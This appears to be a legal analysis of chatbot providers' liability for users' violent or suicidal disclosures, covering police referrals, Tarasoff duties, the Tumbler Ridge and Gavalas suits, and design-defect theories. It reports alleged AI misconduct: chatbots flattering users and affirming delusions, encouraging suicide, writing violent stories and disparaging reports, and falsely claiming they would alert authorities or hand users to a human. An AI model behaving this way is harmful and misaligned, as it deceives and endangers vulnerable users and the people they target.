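# AI Developers' Legal Liability for Harms That Follow From What Users Tell Chatbots, and How Profit Bears on It

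## What providers see in users' chats, and the legal terms involved

People tell chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that they want to die, have committed a crime, or mean to hurt a particular person, and they may tell nobody else. The companies that run these chatbots ("providers") keep a record of each conversation, called a chat log, and use software to scan it for signs of danger. When the software marks a conversation as dangerous, the provider must decide whether to ignore the warning, close the user's account, or call the police.

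Each choice can lead to a lawsuit. If the provider ignores the warning and the user attacks someone, the victim can sue the provider for not reporting it. The victim could bring much the same suit if the provider only closed the account, because a ban does nothing to stop the planned attack. And if the provider calls the police about someone who was joking or writing a novel, that user may sue over an arrest, a damaged reputation or a breach of privacy.

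### From the chat log to the police

How long a chat log lasts depends on the provider and the user's settings. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users can reduce that to three months, according to *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours, according to an automated assessment of the terms by Terms.Law (2026). Google can keep chats selected for human review for up to three years, even if the user deletes everything. These periods matter in a lawsuit because the chat log is usually the best evidence of what the user said and what the provider could have known.

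OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, gives the fullest public account of the next steps. OpenAI scans chats with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. It also looks for patterns across a long conversation, or across several, because one message may look harmless by itself. But OpenAI has conceded that its safety features work more reliably in short exchanges, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

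A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of OpenAI's rules, or escalate the case. If a breach is serious enough, OpenAI aims to immediately close all of the user's accounts, and the user can appeal. Staff investigate a small share of cases further, rating the risk against structured criteria and sometimes consulting mental-health experts. At this stage OpenAI decides whether to make a referral, which means giving a user's chats or identity to the police without being ordered to.

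On 30 October OpenAI announced two measures that stop short of a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI does not automatically refer chats about suicide to the police, citing users' privacy. ChatGPT instead points the user to crisis lines. If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, OpenAI may also alert the parent in rare cases of acute distress.

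*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), by the commentator Markus Brinsa, describes two referrals by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, that give an idea of the timing. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local paper he had been joking, and by early September police had neither arrested nor charged him. About six weeks later, at 5:10 a.m. on a Saturday, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *'You are never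 truly anonymous'*, and she now faces a felony charge. The sheriff says she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

Four days is a long delay if a threat is imminent. Anthropic has not said when its software raised the flag or when a person first read it, so the delay could have occurred at any stage.

### What the providers publish, and what they leave out

Most referrals to the police are voluntary, because companies generally have no duty to report what they find, according to *Law Enforcement Referral*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for content-moderation staff. The main exception in US law is child sexual abuse material. A federal statute requires a provider that learns of such material to report it to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house, as the law firm Traverse Legal explains in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* OpenAI sent the CyberTipline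 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. No comparable federal statute specifies when a provider must report a threat of murder, so each company writes its own rule.

OpenAI contacts the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It has used the words "imminent" and "credible" since at least June 2025, but it now applies them more loosely. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had loosened its criteria several months earlier. A user no longer has to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. O'Leary wrote that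 OpenAI would refer that account under the newer criteria. Predicting which chats OpenAI will refer therefore requires the structured criteria that its staff use, which OpenAI has not published.

In early March, OpenAI also assured the Canadian minister that it would set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and review past cases under the new protocol, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank.

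OpenAI has published one count of its violence referrals to law enforcement, "over 200" between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give the countries involved, the share of cases with a specific target, the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of conversations it had searched. Without the outcomes, outsiders cannot tell how many referrals were false positives, meaning harmless users whom the system wrongly marked as dangerous.

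OpenAI did say that the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. By Rijo's account, the farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August. That puts the arrest around 20 June, before the quarter began, so the case cannot be one of the 200. The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering July to December 2026, but has not committed to particular figures.

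Referrals, in which OpenAI can send chats to police on its own assessment, are separate from the requests for data that governments send to providers. Government agencies asked OpenAI for the content of chats 146 times in the first half of 2026, up from the 75 it reported for the previous half-year. OpenAI sets a much higher bar for these requests than for referrals. OpenAI (2026) promises in its policy on government requests to give content to US police only on a warrant or its equivalent, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so a detective who wants to read a suspect's chats usually has to persuade a judge. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and gave up data in response to one.

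Anthropic publishes no threshold for calling the police. Its privacy policy covers what it may do, and the list is broad. Anthropic may pass on personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for one of four purposes:

- to comply with the law or with legal process
- to prevent serious harm to a person or to property
- to detect, prevent or address fraud or other illegal activity
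- to enforce its terms and protect the rights, property or safety of Anthropic, its users or others

The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. Its changes apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). Anthropic's earlier reports on government requests had already allowed for handing over data in emergencies, so a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, oversimplifies when it presents the clause as a switch from requiring a warrant to trusting the company's good faith. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's privacy policy also relies on the company's good faith. Both clauses permit the company to hand over data but leave open when it will do so.

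Anthropic does not publish a count of referrals either. Its *System trust reporting* gives half-yearly figures on requests from governments, which are different from referrals. The nearest substitute is a small local site's account of police records in San Francisco. According to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the company has filed at least nine police reports this year over threats to its staff and offices. Five of them concerned threats that users made inside Claude, and Anthropic identified the users even where its security staff doubted that the threat was credible. If the site has read the records correctly, Anthropic's working threshold for reporting is lower than OpenAI's, at least when Anthropic is the target. But Anthropic reported these threats as their victim, so these cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a threat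 against a stranger.

Google appears not to publish a threshold for reporting Gemini users to the police or a count of such reports. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last revised on 29 June, provides for human reviewers to check whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas. The purpose of this review is to improve Google's services, though Google may well have a separate team that handles threats.

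### Negligence, defective products and allegations

Most claims that a provider should have acted are claims of negligence, the law's term for carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to show that each of four things is more likely than not true. These terms come from US law, but Canadian courts use much the same test.

In an invented case, a man called Paul tells a chatbot over two weeks that his former business partner, Ruth, cheated him, and that he is going to wait outside her workshop with a hammer. The provider's software flags the chat. A reviewer reads it, closes the account and does not call the police. Nine days later Paul breaks Ruth's arm, and Ruth sues the provider.

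The plaintiff must first show a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing harm to a particular person, or sometimes to prevent it. She is most likely to lose on this point, because American courts do not ordinarily hold one party liable for failing to stop another's violence. They make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between a therapist and a patient, but they have not settled whether a provider has such a relationship with its users.

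Ruth must also show a breach, meaning that the provider did less than a reasonable provider would have done. Her lawyer would present the provider's published threshold to the jury and argue that the reviewer ignored it. Courts generally allow a company's own rule as evidence, though they do not treat it as the legal standard. Publishing a clear threshold therefore makes it easier for plaintiffs to argue breach, which may be one reason some providers publish so little. Ruth would have a harder time using a rule that the provider loosened after the attack. US federal rules of evidence, which many states follow in some form, generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier fault.

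To establish causation, Ruth has to show that the attack would probably not have happened if the provider had called the police. She also has to show that the provider's silence is linked closely enough to her broken arm for the law to count it, even though Paul's own crime came in between. The first part, factual causation, is harder to prove than it looks. Anthropic recently passed a user's messages to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters, and the South Korean police who visited him found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). Officers who visited Paul might have found a hammer in a toolbox and left.

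The last element, damage, is easy to show in Ruth's case because she has a broken arm, medical bills and weeks without work. But the requirement rules out many complaints. If a neighbour had stopped Paul at the gate, Ruth would probably have no negligence claim, however careless the reviewer had been.

Product liability depends on whether a defect in what the company sold caused the harm. In some forms, the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. A defect can lie in the design, in the manufacture of a particular item, or in missing warnings. For design defects, many US courts ask whether a safer, workable alternative existed. Ruth's lawyer might argue that the chatbot should have ended the conversation when Paul kept returning to the hammer, or that it agreed with his grievances and reinforced them. Under this theory, it matters much less whether a reviewer saw the chat. The provider would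 argue, among other things, that a chatbot is a service, not a product.

Much of what the public knows about real cases comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. A complaint contains allegations, which are one side's untested account. The provider usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, in which it argues that it would not be legally liable even if every alleged fact were true. The judge therefore assumes the alleged facts are true when deciding the motion. A plaintiff who survives the motion has shown that the claim is legally possible, but has not proved what happened. That proof would come later, after the two sides exchange documents, but the parties often settle first. Criminal charges are also unproven accusations, including those against the woman in Florida and the farmer in Brazil, which are based on their chats.

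Views on these lawsuits fall into roughly four camps. Some people believe that a provider that learns of a serious threat has a duty to act on it, much as a therapist does. Others blame the chatbot's design, which they say drew the user in or helped the plan along well before any reviewer saw it. Defenders of the providers say that the person who commits the violence is responsible, and that a company should not pay for what its users do. Those who put confidentiality first fear that people in trouble will stop confiding in chatbots if a company may report what they say to the police.

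## The case for a legal duty to act on what users disclose

In most US states, a therapist who hears a patient seriously threaten another person must do something to protect that person. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government of British Columbia and some legal scholars want courts to place a similar duty on chatbot providers. They argue that a company whose own staff have read a threat is no longer a bystander, and that calling the police would be a small burden. Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, makes the legal argument in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, starting from the California case that created the therapist's duty.

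### Tarasoff and its limits

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that Poddar should be hospitalized and notified the campus police. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer. Poddar killed her in October, after she came home.

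Her parents sued the university, its clinicians and its police, and a trial court dismissed the case. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court revived the claim against the therapists. It held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court had described this as a duty to warn in 1974, but after a rehearing it chose the broader word "protect", since a warning will not always be the right step. The two sides later settled, so no jury decided whether the clinicians had been careless.

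The judges derived the duty from the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police knew about the threat and had detained Poddar, but they owed Tarasoff no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with him or her. This less-discussed part of the ruling is awkward for anyone suing a provider, because in California, knowing about a threat does not by itself create a duty to act on it.

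California's legislature wrote a narrower version of the duty into a statute in 1985. It makes a therapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, so a therapist who merely should have noticed the danger is not liable. A 2013 amendment dropped the word "warn" and kept "protect", and therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it, and four recognise no such duty. In ten states the duty comes from court decisions instead of a statute. All of these rules deal with mental-health care, and a judge who applied them to a software company would be making new law.

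Two California cases show the limits of the duty, even for professionals. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the county had custody of a juvenile offender who had said that, if released, he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, though he did not say which one. The county let him go home to his mother on temporary leave, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy who lived nearby. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police, the offender's mother or families in the area. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn any of them, because the offender had not threatened an identifiable victim and the judges doubted that such general warnings would do much good.

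Bellah v. Greenson (1978) concerned a psychiatrist's patient, a young woman who killed herself with an overdose. Her parents said that the psychiatrist knew she was suicidal and should have told them. A California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warn to suicide, reasoning that confidentiality should give way only when a patient endangers other people. But the court accepted that a psychiatrist who takes no proper steps to prevent a patient's suicide can breach his ordinary duty of care to that patient. The parents lost on this point only because they had sued too late.

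### How the duty might reach providers

Much of Lior's case depends on confidentiality. The Tarasoff court required therapists to break a confidence that professional ethics and the law of evidence protect. Users of general-purpose chatbots have weaker protection, so she thinks a duty to disclose would be easier to justify for providers than it was for therapists. But she does not resolve a difficulty with this argument. Confidentiality is also part of what makes the therapist's relationship special, so if a chat with ChatGPT is less confidential than a therapy session, the provider can argue that the relationship is weaker too and creates no duty.

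Her proposed duty is modest, applying to conversations that a provider's software has already flagged, so the company would have less reason to open other users' chats. A provider might meet it by restricting an account or, in extreme cases, by alerting the police or an emergency contact. She regards Tumbler Ridge as a relatively straightforward case because classifiers flagged the chats and people then read them. A claim for breach of this duty would also be ordinary negligence, so a court could decide it without settling whether a chatbot is a product or how the model arrived at a particular answer.

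Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that much of the violent talk providers see names no victim. She also concedes that too broad a duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring, since they may have no duty to act on disclosures they don't know about. She expects courts to reject this wilful blindness, though no court has yet had to decide the point for a chatbot.

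OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, so its law matters more than any other state's. A plaintiff in California could try to establish the duty through a special relationship or a voluntary undertaking.

The best precedent for a new special relationship is Regents v. Superior Court (2018). In 2009 a student at the University of California, Los Angeles stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. He had complained for months that other students were insulting him, and staff suspected he was hallucinating. The California Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its enrolled students and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence during classes and similar activities. It noted that students depend on the university for a safe place to learn, and that the university controls that place.

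A provider also has a good deal of control, since it writes the rules, scans the conversations, trains the model that replies and can close the account. Some users depend on it heavily, and a few say they have nobody else to talk to. The comparison is weaker when the victim is not a user. UCLA owed a duty to Rosen because she was its student, and the court emphasised that such duties cover a limited community, not the public at large. A user who comes to harm is at least in Rosen's position. Someone whom a user attacks may never have used a chatbot, and the plaintiff then has to rely on Tarasoff and show that the provider's relationship with the attacker resembles a therapist's with a patient.

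The theory of voluntary undertaking avoids that comparison. People with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help and doing it badly. The textbook example is a railway that stations a watchman at a crossing although no law requires one. If the watchman leaves his post and a train hits a driver who had come to rely on him, the railway may be liable. Providers have likewise chosen to scan for violent plans, employ reviewers and ban people. OpenAI also tells the public that it will notify the police of imminent and credible threats.

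However, under the usual rule in US courts, an injured outsider has to show that the volunteer's carelessness increased the danger, that the volunteer had taken over a duty somebody else owed to the victim, or that the harm happened because someone relied on the help. Scanning that merely fails to prevent an attack leaves the victim no worse off than if the company had never scanned. And making providers liable just for scanning would give them a reason to stop, which is Lior's worry.

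### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI does not dispute the outline of what happened. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company considered alerting the police but decided not to (Associated Press, 2026). It said the chats did not meet its threshold, which then required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept talking to ChatGPT. The company says it did not learn of the second account until after the attack.

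According to the authorities, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School with a long gun and a modified handgun, killed five children and an educator, and killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted another 27 people wounded.

OpenAI went to the police after the shooting. It has since made concessions in public, though not in court. O'Leary acknowledged in the letter to the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account to the police under its present criteria. In late April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to WFTV, a Florida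 television station. An apology does not concede a legal duty, and in British Columbia's courts a 2006 statute would stop plaintiffs from using one as proof of fault.

The lawsuits allege much more than OpenAI has conceded. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker shot three times as she tried to lock the library door, sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on 9 March. According to Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, the family alleges that about a dozen OpenAI employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm in the June 2025 chats and suggested contacting Canadian police, and that the company's leaders refused. The family also alleges that Van Rootselaar used her second account to plan a mass shooting and to get a kind of counselling from ChatGPT.

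On 29 April seven families, including Maya's, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), their two main complaints are that OpenAI should have called the police and that its GPT-4o model was a defective product that accepted and elaborated violent thoughts instead of challenging them. They also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports that a 90-page complaint includes details of the conversations and alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the attacker.

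Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In a statement supporting the claims, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

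In the most damaging allegation, the plaintiffs in the September suits claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which examines dangerous accounts, judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team overruled it. Global affairs handles public relations, public policy and political relationships under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses Lehane of worrying about the political and public-relations fallout instead of the community's safety. In one complaint, a seventh-grade teacher alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

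That passage includes the phrase "on information and belief", which lawyers use when they believe something is true but lack first-hand evidence, which they hope to obtain when the two sides exchange documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has denied the allegation, saying that Lehane had no part in the referral decision, that the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that political and public-relations factors played no role. The statement Bond quotes contains no denial that some reviewers wanted to call the police. So it is fairly well established that there was a debate inside OpenAI, but who settled it and why are disputed.

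The plaintiffs do not need to prove a bad motive to win a negligence claim. If the company's own threat assessors recommended a call, that is strong evidence of what a reasonable provider would have done. Motive could greatly affect the amount awarded, because California allows punitive damages on top of compensation where there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company that overrode a safety recommendation to protect its image would be much more exposed to punitive damages than one that made an honest misjudgement. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024 and is not involved in the suits, sees the problem as structural. He told Bond that the only people who look at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

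British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). When it hired lawyers in July, it compared the case to its earlier litigation against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies and said it wanted help with the cost of rebuilding, including a new school. Sharma also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In early December a federal judge declined to keep all of the conversations sealed.

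OpenAI, which has asked the court to dismiss the suits, says that it lacks a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Nobody at OpenAI was treating Van Rootselaar, so the families have to broaden the idea of a special relationship. They have some basis for doing so. If ChatGPT was acting as her counsellor, as the Gebala family alleges, and trained staff then assessed how dangerous she was, the company was performing two of a therapist's functions. The ban does not necessarily defeat the families' argument, because Poddar had also stopped seeing his therapist by the time he killed Tarasoff, and the court still allowed the claim.

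Thompson is the greater obstacle. If the chats of June 2025 named no person and no school, the threat closely resembles the one against an unspecified child in Alameda County, and the California Supreme Court held in that case that the county did not even have to tell the police. The families could reply that a call about Van Rootselaar would have been more useful than the warnings in Thompson, because police can visit one person and check for guns but cannot guard every child in a district. On my reading of the two cases, this distinction has force.

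 The wording of Thompson still favours OpenAI, and a trial judge in California would have to find a way around it.

Canadian law may treat the families better on this point. In 1998 an Ontario court held the Toronto police liable to a woman who had survived a serial rapist. Officers knew that he preyed on women in apartments with balconies in her neighbourhood, but they had not warned those women. Liability did not depend on the police being able to name the next victim. However, that case concerned the police, and no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty, according to the newsletter kylaleelawyer. The newsletter also notes that a British Columbia statute sharply limits what families can recover when a child is killed, which may help explain why so many of them sued in California. The California judge may first have to decide which jurisdiction's law applies.

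Voluntary undertaking is a weaker basis for these suits. OpenAI chose to scan, review and ban, but the students and teachers did not know it was watching Van Rootselaar's chats, so they could not have relied on it. The families would have to show that closing the account increased the danger, perhaps by driving her to a second account that the company did not connect with the first. That is possible, but they would need evidence that OpenAI would have watched her more closely if it had left the original account open.

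Even if a duty existed, British Columbia would have to prove that a call eight months before the shooting probably would have prevented it. Its claim that a call "could" have done so is not enough to establish negligence.

### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026 a father sued Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. He alleges that his son came to believe he was in a romantic relationship with Gemini, and that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life so the two could "be together". According to Lior's account of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted or suspended it. Gavalas had reportedly sent pictures of knives and a video in which he wept and said he loved the chatbot.

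Lior thinks so many flags could be enough to support a duty to protect him, for example by restricting his access or alerting the authorities. She also proposes that adults name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot, because a provider that learns of a suicide risk often has nobody obvious to tell.

The special-relationship argument is stronger here than for the Tumbler Ridge families in one respect, because the victim was Google's own user. His father can rely on the reasoning in Regents, where the university owed its duty to the student who was hurt. Bellah does not rule this out, since it left room for a claim that a psychiatrist had failed to take care of a patient. But in Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to counsellors who were not therapists. A young man who had been seeing church pastors for counselling had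 killed himself, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. Google would argue that a chatbot is even less like a psychiatrist than a pastor is. The father's best answer is that no pastor in Nally encouraged the suicide, but that argument concerns what Gemini said more than Google's failure to act on the flags.

The 38 flags are also less informative than they sound. A program generated them, and the allegation does not establish that any employee read the chats. In Tumbler Ridge, people at OpenAI did read the user's chats. Flags can also serve several purposes, and if Google used these to improve its answers and not to protect users, it is hard to say that it had undertaken to protect Gavalas. The father would need internal records to show who received the flags and what they were supposed to do with them. Without those records, he can show only that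 Google could have known about the danger, which is not enough to create a duty in California.

### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

In the third case, the person in danger wrote to the provider herself. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in April, describes a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced he had found a cure for sleep apnea. Doe, his former girlfriend, alleges that GPT-4o told him powerful people were watching him and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". She also alleges that it wrote dozens of psychological reports about her in clinical language, including one that gave her a "Final Integrity Score" of 26% and him 96%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

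On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day, saying it would consider no further appeals. The next day it told him it had made a mistake and restored his access. He then wrote to the company's Trust and Safety team to demand his paid subscription back, and linked to a report that gave Doe's full name. Staff had just been treating his messages as a login problem when he wrote again, in capital letters, that he needed help fast and that it was "a matter of life or death".

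On 13 November Doe asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. She identified him by name and email address, called him her stalker, and explained how he was using ChatGPT against her. The next day she received a reply from the company's support address that called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was "carefully reviewing" what she had sent. She heard nothing more. Over the next two months, she alleges, he left her threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a message implying that she might be dead, and texted her to ask who was going to kill her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and, the day before Doe sued, ordered his release because the state had failed to move him to a mental-health facility in time.

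Doe has not seen his chat logs and bases her account of them on the reports and emails he sent her. That evidence does not fully support one of her allegations. She says that the employee who restored the account in August had reviewed conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". She knows the titles from a screenshot he sent her on or about 25 September, almost four weeks after the decision. The conversations may have existed in August, but the screenshot does not prove it. The correspondence is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI will have its own copies. OpenAI said in April that it was reviewing the claims and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

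Of the three, Doe has the strongest claim that OpenAI owed her a duty. She gave the company her name and told it who was threatening her, so she avoids the problem that defeated the parents in Thompson, and no one at OpenAI had to infer from ambiguous chats that she might be at risk. She still has to show that OpenAI's relationship with her stalker resembles a therapist's with a patient, and her argument on that point is no stronger than the Tumbler Ridge families'.

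She may not need to, though, because OpenAI took the active step of giving the account back. Her first claim is for negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a person liable, for example, for lending a car to someone he knows is drunk. The general reluctance to punish people for failing to prevent someone else's wrongdoing is much weaker when the defendant supplied the means. OpenAI can reply that a chatbot account is not like a car, and that a mistaken ban for weapons content would tell it little about a danger to a former girlfriend. With her November letter, she answered the second point for everything that happened afterwards.

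The reply also gives Doe her best facts for a voluntary undertaking, because in it OpenAI told an identified person in danger that it was looking into her report. In Barnes v. Yahoo (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive promised to have them taken down, but nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court held that Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, barred her negligent undertaking claim, but it allowed her to sue on the promise. Doe's case is stronger in one respect, since ChatGPT itself wrote the reports about her, but it is weaker because the support email promised a review, not a ban. She would also have to show that she relied on the promise, for example by putting off a request for a protective order, though her negligence claims do not depend on such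 reliance.

Her injuries raise a separate difficulty. She alleges panic attacks, damage to her reputation and work, and thoughts of suicide, but not that he physically attacked her. California courts are more cautious about negligence claims for emotional distress than about claims for a gunshot wound. The families at Tumbler Ridge suffered terrible injuries, but it is less certain that they were owed a duty.

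In November, Doe wanted less than a police referral. OpenAI could have reopened its existing file and closed the account again without predicting a murder or giving anyone's chats to the authorities. She goes further in her lawsuit, asking the court to compel OpenAI to warn the people its records identify as targets. Most of them have never written to the company and may not know that they appear in anyone's chats.

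## The case that the chatbot's design is at fault

By the time Doe wrote to OpenAI in November 2025, ChatGPT had already been writing clinical-sounding reports about her for her stalker. People who blame the chatbot's design object more to those reports than to the company's failure to follow up on her letter. In their view, the main wrong is selling a product that is built to keep people talking and responds badly when someone discloses a delusion, a violent plan or a wish to die. Even a prompt call to the police would come after the product had done much of its damage.

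In a November 2025 memorandum, lawyers for seven plaintiffs object to the chatbot's stored memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. The memorandum accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

Two of the cases show how a chatbot can respond badly to a disclosure. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Joshua Enneking told ChatGPT that he was thinking of suicide, and it replied that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, but then did not. The parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human when it could not, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Both men later killed themselves. If these accounts are accurate, ChatGPT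 claimed a safety function that it lacked, and a person who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it.

### Design defect and failure to warn

A product has a design defect when its design makes it dangerous, even if it was made exactly as designed. Courts usually use two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The risk-benefit test asks whether the dangers of a design outweigh its benefits, and usually whether the manufacturer could have adopted a safer alternative at an acceptable cost.

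California has let plaintiffs use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Its risk-benefit test is unusually helpful to plaintiffs because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court favours the consumer expectations test and does not require proof of a safer alternative design.

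Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a good feature to try the tests on. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The best-documented example is the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who never finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had found a mathematical theory that broke modern cryptography. According to the Florida Attorney General, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is much weaker evidence, because "yes" is the right answer to most requests, such as shortening an email.

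Florida argues under the consumer expectations test that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, which is surely true. Flattery alone is a harder case, since regular users have seen chatbots do it. OpenAI could also cite Soule v. General Motors (1994), in which the California Supreme Court confined the test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. A language model's training is far outside that experience. The plaintiffs would answer that jurors need no engineering knowledge to see that a chatbot should not praise a plan for suicide.

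The risk-benefit test suits flattery better. A warm, agreeable chatbot is pleasant to use, and people may tell it things they have told nobody else, but it may also agree with a delusion. The safer alternative is the same chatbot trained to disagree more often, and OpenAI's own actions are evidence that this is feasible. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release, admitting that the answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". That August it said its new GPT-5 showed significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance, according to Fortune (2025).

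Ordinarily a plaintiff could not use the later model to prove that the earlier one was at fault. But California's state courts have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases since 1974, which gives families there a good reason to claim both that the product was defective and that the company was careless.

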